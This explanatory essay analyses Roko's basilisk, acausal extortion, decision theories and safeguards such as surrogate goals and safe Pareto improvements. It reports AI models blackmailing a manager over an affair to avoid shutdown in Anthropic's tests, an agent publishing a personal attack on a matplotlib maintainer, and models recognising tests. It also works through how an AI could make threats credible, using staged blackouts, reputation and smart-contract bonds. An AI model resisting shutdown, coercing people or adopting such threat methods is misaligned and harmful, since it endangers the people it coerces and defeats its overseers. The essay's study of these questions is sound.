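An EDT AI that hadn't yet looked at its history might have a reason to punish. If it believed that people had been good at predicting its choice, deciding to punish would be evidence that many of them had helped create it, just as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is evidence that the million is there. But it would have to look at its history to find out whom to punish, and once it had looked, it would no longer have this reason, so it would need to commit to punishing before it looked.

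That leaves an AI that chooses policies, as an FDT agent does. Alignment Forum's account uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to illustrate how such an AI's threat could work. Alice lives first and has a copy of Bob's source code. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she has a reason to pay him, although he has never spoken to her. If his code showed that he followed CDT, she would know that he wouldn't punish her.

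To see when punishing would be a good policy, suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument. The AI gains 100 units of value from each person who helps and loses one unit for each person it punishes. Suppose also that if people can foresee its policy perfectly, 900 help an AI that would punish them for not helping, and none help an AI that wouldn't. If they can't foresee its policy at all, ten help out of fear, whatever the AI would really do.

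| What people can foresee | AI's result if it would punish | AI's result if it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Its policy | 900 × 100 − 100 = 89,900 | 0 |
| Nothing about its policy | 10 × 100 − 990 = 10 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

In the second row, the AI gets the same help whether or not it punishes anyone, so punishment wastes 990 units. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that an AI that could influence people this way would do best if they believed the threat and it didn't carry it out.

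The AI doesn't need people to predict it very well, though. With these figures, punishing is worthwhile if it brings in just ten more helpers out of 1,000. If the AI lost a hundredth of a unit by punishing someone, one more helper would be enough. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* objects that torture might be worthwhile even if it made people only slightly more likely to cooperate. ("Acausal" extortion is extortion by someone who cannot affect you when you decide.) So the case for punishing depends on whether people's behaviour is linked to the AI's actual policy at all.

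### The weaker mind makes the forecast

The argument can seem like a version of Newcomb's problem in which the superintelligence is the predictor. In fact, the people are in the predictor's position:

| | Newcomb's problem | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the forecast | The predictor | People today |
| Whose choice they forecast | Yours | The AI's |
| What they do before that choice | Fill the box or leave it empty | Help or don't help |
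| What it costs to be worth rewarding | Giving up $1,000 | Punishing people who didn't help |

Nobody has a record of predicting superintelligences, unlike Newcomb's predictor, which has predicted people's choices with 99% accuracy. The AI may come to understand people far better than they understand it, but only after they have acted.

Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position to the AI. An FDT agent pays the driver after reaching the city because she could tell in the desert whether he would pay. If she could only guess, hitchhikers who kept their money would be rescued as often as those who paid, and an FDT agent would keep his money. An AI that chooses policies would likewise have no reason to punish people who had only guessed what it would do.

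*On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a short proof that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof doesn't rule out predicting one particular decision, just as a beginner at chess can often foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as saying that although we can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, we may learn the consequences of running it by inspecting its design.

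But the easiest prediction to make about a capable AI is that it won't waste resources. That is a reason to expect it not to punish people unless it gains something by doing so, and it gains only if people can tell whether it would really punish them. Nobody has designed this AI yet, so people can't inspect its design. Its eventual designers may be able to predict it much better, but they could also build something else. Yudkowsky says that if he had expected a particular design to torture people for not helping, he would have chosen a different one.

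*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an FAQ by the LessWrong user Raemon, makes the same point for readers who are anxious about the basilisk, because the site's moderators hear from a new one about once a month. Raemon writes that a person who vaguely imagines a future AI is not simulating it in enough detail to make a deal with it, and that such a detailed simulation might take a brain the size of a planet.

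### Could a simple argument replace a simulation?

You can sometimes predict what someone will do without simulating them. *Acausal normalcy* observes that two agents can reach an agreement more efficiently by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other than by running simulations. Simulations can run into an endless regress, as the Baron's and the Countess's models of each other did, but there are ways to construct proofs that avoid it. Proofs could help Alice, who has Bob's code, but they don't help people today, because a proof about what a program will do has to start from some facts about the program.

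A recent LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, argues that the basilisk's reasoning is simple enough for people and AIs to share. Both can ask whether punishing people who don't help would lead to more AIs like the basilisk. If they all answer yes, people help and the AI punishes those who don't, which makes the answer correct. The idea disturbs many people, which the post takes as a sign that the answer is yes.

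Readers' fear of the basilisk shows that they respond to the story, but not that they respond to the AI's policy. Someone who read Roko's post in 2010 would have read the same words whatever any future AI was going to do. Roko also accepts that the opposite expectation might be self-fulfilling. If people expect no punishment and don't help, the AI gains nothing by punishing them. The argument is therefore consistent with both outcomes, so even someone who follows it correctly can't tell which to expect.

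*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also tries to answer the objection that punishment would take too many resources. It describes an AI that cares about how many possible worlds contain it and carries out the threat in only a few of them, chosen at random. This would take fewer resources, and the AI could make the punishment worse to offset its lower probability. But if people's behaviour isn't linked to the AI's policy, the AI gains nothing by punishing them, however few resources it uses.

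The link could be stronger for other victims. Another commenter under Raemon's FAQ agrees that this kind of extortion probably doesn't work between people and AIs, but worries about what will happen once advanced AI exists. An early AI that could study the design of its successor would be much closer to Alice's position than any person is now.

### Refusing as a policy

The Alignment Forum's account of the basilisk recommends a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail. In his original comment, Yudkowsky similarly advised accepting deals that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. The reasoning is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail, but it works less well here than you might expect.

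Suppose again that people can foresee the AI's policy perfectly. If all 1,000 of them refuse, the AI would use 1,000 units punishing them and gain nothing, so it doesn't adopt the policy. But if ten of them would give in, their help is worth 1,000 units, and punishing the other 990 uses only 990. The AI gains from the threat unless more than 99% of people refuse, because one person's help is worth 100 times what the AI uses to punish one person.

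The AI could spare people who would have refused no matter what it did, since threatening them achieves nothing. But if 900 people give in and 100 refuse, sparing the refusers saves it only 100 units, the value of a single helper. If two people who would have helped refused instead to get the exemption, the AI would lose by offering it. So one person's refusal might not protect them if others gave in. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all refused, but each person is afraid of refusing while others help.

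This would be a serious problem if people could read the AI's policy. Since they can't, the AI has no reason to punish anyone, even people who never committed to refusing. Committing to refuse may still help against blackmailers whom people can predict, but there is no general theory of when it works. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or shown which theories related to FDT would give in to blackmail.

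### Rival AIs with opposite demands

Even someone who took the threat seriously would have to know what the AI wanted. If two laboratories are competing to build a superintelligence, a donation to one may delay the other, and either laboratory's AI might punish people who had helped its rival. Another AI could punish people for giving in to threats.

Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and you give up little by believing. Leben explains in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) that there are many possible gods, and some might punish you for believing in the wrong one. The anthropologist Beth Singler also connects Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats thought experiments about superintelligence as a form of implicit religion.

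Let a be the chance that an AI will punish you if you don't help, and b the chance that one will punish you if you do. With the earlier figures, you should help only if a exceeds b by more than one in 100,000. The objection works if the two chances are close, or so uncertain that you can't tell which is larger.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that rival AIs would be good at cooperating and could settle on one demand. An AI also seems more likely to want to exist than to want not to exist. These points give some reason to think that *a* is larger than *b*. But people would also have to predict what the AIs would agree on, and the AIs might just as easily agree not to punish anyone. The same post accepts that an AI friendly to living beings might attack one that tortured them. If this risk reduced the torturer's resources by a millionth on average, the threat would have to gain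 it at least that much to be worthwhile.

People could also try to threaten the blackmailer in return. A participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a proposal by Rolf Nelson to commit now to building thousands of AIs that would simulate the blackmailer and punish it if it tortured anyone. Another objects that this would create minds in order to make them suffer, which is what the blackmailer was doing wrong. For the counter-threat to work, the blackmailer would also need to be sure that people would keep their word. A third participant says that an AI that believed in this kind of extortion would probably be too busy placating its own future punishers to spend resources on people who died long ago.

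### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

You might conclude that the AI almost certainly won't punish you and still worry, because even a tiny chance of a bad enough punishment would outweigh what you would give up by helping. This problem is called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) developed it as a version of Pascal's wager without infinite rewards.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives an example in which the victim is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. Suppose that the AI gives this claim a probability of one in a trillion, that the resources are worth 10 paperclips to it, and that the threat would cost it a quadrillion:

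Pay: a loss of 10

Refuse: 1 quadrillion × 1 in a trillion = a loss of 1,000

The AI pays the mugger whether it follows EDT or CDT. If it had given the claim a lower probability, the mugger could have threatened more paperclips.

The mugger can't keep winning in this way if the probability falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows. It seems reasonable to be more sceptical of more extravagant threats, but nothing guarantees that the probability will always fall fast enough. Another defence is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If no punishment could be worse for you than losing a million units, you could ignore the basilisk whenever its probability was below one in 100,000. The paper suggests that an AI might even change its own utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximised utility.

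Leben would consider only risks that pass some threshold of plausibility. He argues that two risks pass it: AI could destroy humanity, or humanity could die out because it never built a superintelligence that could have saved it. He treats both as infinite losses that cancel out, leaving only AI's ordinary benefits to consider. But if each option has some chance of an infinite loss, both expected values are infinitely bad, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give zero, so expected utility can't rank the options. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence may leave standard expected value theory unable to rank our options, and that a strong enough extension of the theory could solve the problem. Someone who thinks that vast stakes force them to obey the basilisk would first need a theory that can compare such stakes and also counts the vast harms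 that might follow from obeying.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that the basilisk is more plausible than a mugger with magic powers, because people might build a superintelligence within a few decades. That is a fair point about whether a superintelligence will exist, but it is improbable that one would punish people for failing to predict what they had no means of predicting. A superintelligence would be well placed to know that they had only been guessing.

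## Could a superintelligent AI make people believe its threats?

The basilisk's threat has little effect on people because nobody can examine an AI that doesn't exist. An AI that is already running can write to its victims, show them what it can do and study how they respond. But like the man who threatened the farmer, it would usually gain nothing by carrying out a threat after a victim refused.

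Suppose a superintelligent AI demands $10 million from a city and threatens to shut down the city's power grid if it refuses. A shutdown would cost the city $500 million. It would also cost the AI the equivalent of $30 million, because engineers would find and close the security holes the AI had used. The AI needs the ability to shut down the grid, a reason or a mechanism to do so if the city refuses, and a forecast that the city will pay. It must also give the city grounds to believe the threat.

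Power may be the easiest of these to show. The AI could announce a time and then black out one street at that time, though this might help engineers find the weakness. An AI with enough power might not bother with threats, since it could take the money itself. Threats are more useful to an AI that needs something only people can give it, such as permission to keep running.

The AI might follow through on a threat to build a reputation. Suppose it plans to threaten ten more cities, and attacking the first would make each of them 40 percentage points more likely to pay. The attack would then bring in an extra 10 × 0.4 × $10 million = $40 million on average, which is more than it costs. The last city has less to fear, because attacking it wouldn't make any other city more likely to pay. The AI could also commit itself through a mechanism, such as the unstoppable program in Mechanical Blackmail.

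As in the farmer's case, a good forecast lets the AI commit to attacking everyone who refuses and still gain more than it loses. Here that would be true if fewer than one city in four refused. A city that knows how well the AI predicts people has more reason to suspect that the AI has made such a commitment, though the forecast doesn't prove to the city that the AI will follow through.

Like the farmer, the city doesn't have to be certain, since paying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than two percentage points. But the city knows that bluffing takes the AI almost no effort. If only one in a hundred such threats is genuine, refusing costs the city $5 million on average, so it should keep its $10 million. An eloquent message won't change that, because a bluffing AI could have written the same one. The better an AI is at deceiving people, the less they can learn from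 what it tells them. The city also has to believe that paying will protect it, but the AI could demand another $10 million the next day.

### Programs that read each other

An AI may find it easier to convince another AI. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

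Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get 2 at most, so neither has a reason to switch. But an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced the exact match with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Oesterheld later proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move, but sometimes cooperates without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

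Programs can make threats in the same way. The Baron could submit one that reveals the affair unless the Countess's program pays, and she could read it and see that he wasn't bluffing. But she could submit a program that never pays, which he could read too. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises a family of results showing that almost any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. The Baron can guarantee himself 0 by keeping quiet, while the Countess can't guarantee herself anything better than −100. So there is an equilibrium in which she pays him 10 and another in which he leaves her alone, and being able to read each other's programs doesn't settle which one they should choose.

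The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes a similar point about AIs that can verify each other's code. Such AIs could check each other's cooperative commitments, but aggressive commitments might also become more credible and therefore more attractive. In practice, an AI would also need to know that the code it had read was the code running, and that nobody would replace it later.

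### What could people check?

People would have more trouble checking an AI's commitment. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it would do after a city refused to pay. People can test the model, but it may behave differently if it recognises the test. They would probably have to rely on its reputation, or on some visible device simpler than the AI.

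The AI could show the city a short program that will attack the grid unless a payment arrives. An engineer could easily understand the program but would have trouble confirming that the AI had no hidden way to stop it. The AI would also have to let people check the program without giving them enough information to disable it.

A financial bond might avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose the AI deposits $40 million in a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that anyone can read and nobody can alter. The contract destroys the money if the city refuses to pay and the grid keeps running. Otherwise, it returns the money. After a refusal, attacking would cost the AI $30 million but save it $40 million, so even an AI that followed CDT would attack. People could check the contract's terms without understanding the AI's mind, but they would still have to trust whatever source reported the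 blackout to the contract, and assume that the AI cared about losing the money.

### How present models reason about predictors

Researchers have begun to test which decision theory AI models favour. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it contains 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. Another asks what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself.

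The 2024 study found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour EDT over CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Letting a model reason for longer also increased its understanding and its agreement with EDT. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the questions that test understanding. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes informal tests from 2025 in which every model took one box in Newcomb's problem.

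But these results don't show that the models follow EDT. In comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, members of the dataset's team explain that EDT and FDT agree on almost all of its questions. The exceptions include Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR Blackmail, the termite letter case.

Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it followed FDT in ten. In one transcript, the model considered a blackmail letter like the termite letter, but about a scandal, and rejected EDT's advice to pay.

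Anthropic had no expert labels for FDT's answers and says the model may have been influenced by recognising that it was being tested. The questions also ask what someone in a story should do, and the answers may not reliably show how a model would act if it received a real threat. Anthropic also cites an argument that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful acts, may push models the other way, towards CDT, because it selects acts that cause high reward.

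A model that reasoned like an FDT agent would be a poor target for the termite letter, but it might be better at making threats of its own. If its victims could predict its policy, it might have a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so would gain it nothing. A CDT model would need a reputation or a device like the bond to have such a reason. The difference matters most when the victim is another AI that can read the model's code. Against people who can only guess at its policy, an FDT model has little more reason to carry out a threat than a CDT model.

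### Blackmail in tests

Models have already made threats in experiments. In 2025, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails and let them send messages without human approval. The emails revealed that a manager was having an affair and that the company was going to shut the model down. The model could accept the shutdown or use the affair as leverage. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

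This was ordinary blackmail. The models had a damaging secret and a way to publish it, and didn't need to predict the manager's choice with any accuracy. The percentages show how often the models made threats, not how often they would have followed through. A manager who refused could also have switched the model off at once, which would have stopped it from exposing the secret unless it had scheduled a message in advance.

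According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. The company thinks the behaviour came mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later safety training hadn't corrected the behaviour because that training consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

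Anthropic found that showing an AI's reasons in training examples mattered more than showing its actions. Training a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

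Models may get a perfect score partly because they recognise the test. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it didn't publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic also concedes that its audits can't rule out that a model would take catastrophic action on its own.

AI agents have also tried to coerce people outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It did the harm without threatening it first, so it didn't have to make a threat credible.

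### Surrogate goals

One proposed safeguard would give an AI something harmless for extortionists to threaten. The researcher Tobias Baumann called this a surrogate goal.

Suppose an AI manages a company's factories. An extortionist who always carries out his threats demands 20 units of utility from it, and will otherwise destroy a factory worth 100, at a cost of 10 to himself. The AI gives in to such threats 80% of the time. On average:

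Company: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = a loss of 36

Extortionist: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = a gain of 14

Before anyone makes a threat, the company modifies the AI so that it also cares about a meaningless computer file, and would mind losing the file as much as losing a factory. Deleting the file would cost the extortionist only 1. If he threatens the file and the AI gives in just as often, the averages become:

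Company: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = a loss of 16

Extortionist: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 1 = a gain of 15.8

He prefers to threaten the file, and the company never loses a factory.

But he has to believe that the AI will give in as often. The company would obviously be tempted to tell the AI to ignore threats against a worthless file. If he expected the AI to give in only 70% of the time, threatening the file would earn him 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1 = 13.7, and he would go back to threatening the factory.

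Surrogate goals also make extortion slightly more profitable, which could attract more of it. Another extortionist who had to spend 15 units preparing a threat would do so for an average gain of 15.8, but not for 14. The company would then lose 16 to someone who would otherwise have left it alone.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version that could reduce this problem. The AI would respond to a threat against the file as it would to a threat against the factory that cost only slightly more to carry out. Suppose deleting the file cost the extortionist nothing, and he had to commit to destroying 9.9 units of his own money along with it. His average gain would be 14.02, barely more than before. However, this would leave him almost no reason to risk targeting the surrogate goal. If he thought the AI was even one percentage point less likely to give in, he would threaten the factory instead.

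The Center also suggests that an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before anyone makes other commitments about bargaining, so that an agent that cares about the file decides how to respond to threats. Suppose the company instead fixed the AI's policy on threats first, knowing that it would add the surrogate goal later. The company itself would lose nothing if someone deleted the file, so it might tell the AI to refuse more often. An extortionist who foresaw this might ignore the file.

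People can't protect themselves this way directly, because they can't make themselves care about a meaningless file as much as they care about their homes. The city could let an AI with a surrogate goal negotiate for it, but this would work only if the attacker believed that officials wouldn't overrule the AI.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how people or AIs bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. ("Pareto" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose name economists use for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.)

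Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and raises an army to back up its decision. If both demand it, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were as bad as war:

| | With armies | Without armies |
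|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions would still see a clash as costing them 3, so they should make the same demands as before. But when they clash, the countries now get 1 each instead of a war. Nobody has to know how often the commissions would clash. For example, if each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, they would clash one time in 16, and each country's average result would rise from 0.75 to 1.

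Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, as in program equilibrium. Otherwise, one country could agree to disarm and then send in its army. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises the other side can check only afterwards.

An ordinary compromise can fail because the two sides disagree about what would happen without one. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if they crash, they lose 9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, but both will reject it if each expects to get 5 without it.

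They could instead play with tokens and commit to turning every result into a better one. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 3 instead of 1, two drivers who swerve get 4 each, and each driver loses only 2 in a crash. Each driver faces the same choice as before on a different scale, so they should play the same way. The better results come partly from payments. When one driver wins, for example, the other makes a larger concession that is worth 8 to the winner, who then hands back 3. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common.

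The same idea could apply to a catastrophic threat. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. Two AIs might also replace a war with a simulation of one and accept the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) calls this kind of arrangement renegotiation and shows that, under certain assumptions about what each side believes, both would choose to take part.

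### Would these safeguards make threats easier?

People or AIs might bargain harder if failed negotiations are less dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that demands 60% because it expects a safe Pareto improvement to prevent disaster, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse to take part. If the other side does refuse, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. The two sides could also come into conflict over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

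The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that early AIs or their developers could prevent this by making hasty commitments. For example, a strict rule against an AI changing its own values would also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background.

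Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they wouldn't stop extortion. The company with the surrogate goal still loses 16 units on average, because its AI gives in as often as before. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when a threat fails, whereas a reputation for refusing can discourage people from making the threat at all.

The methods that let AIs verify each other's peaceful commitments could also make threats more credible. When the city thought that only one threat in a hundred was genuine, refusing cost it an average of $5 million. If the AI could prove that it had committed to carrying out its threat, refusing would cost nearly $500 million, and under both EDT and CDT, the city should pay. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants cooperative commitments to advance faster than aggressive ones, but a method for proving that a program will cooperate could probably also prove that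 a program will carry out a threat.
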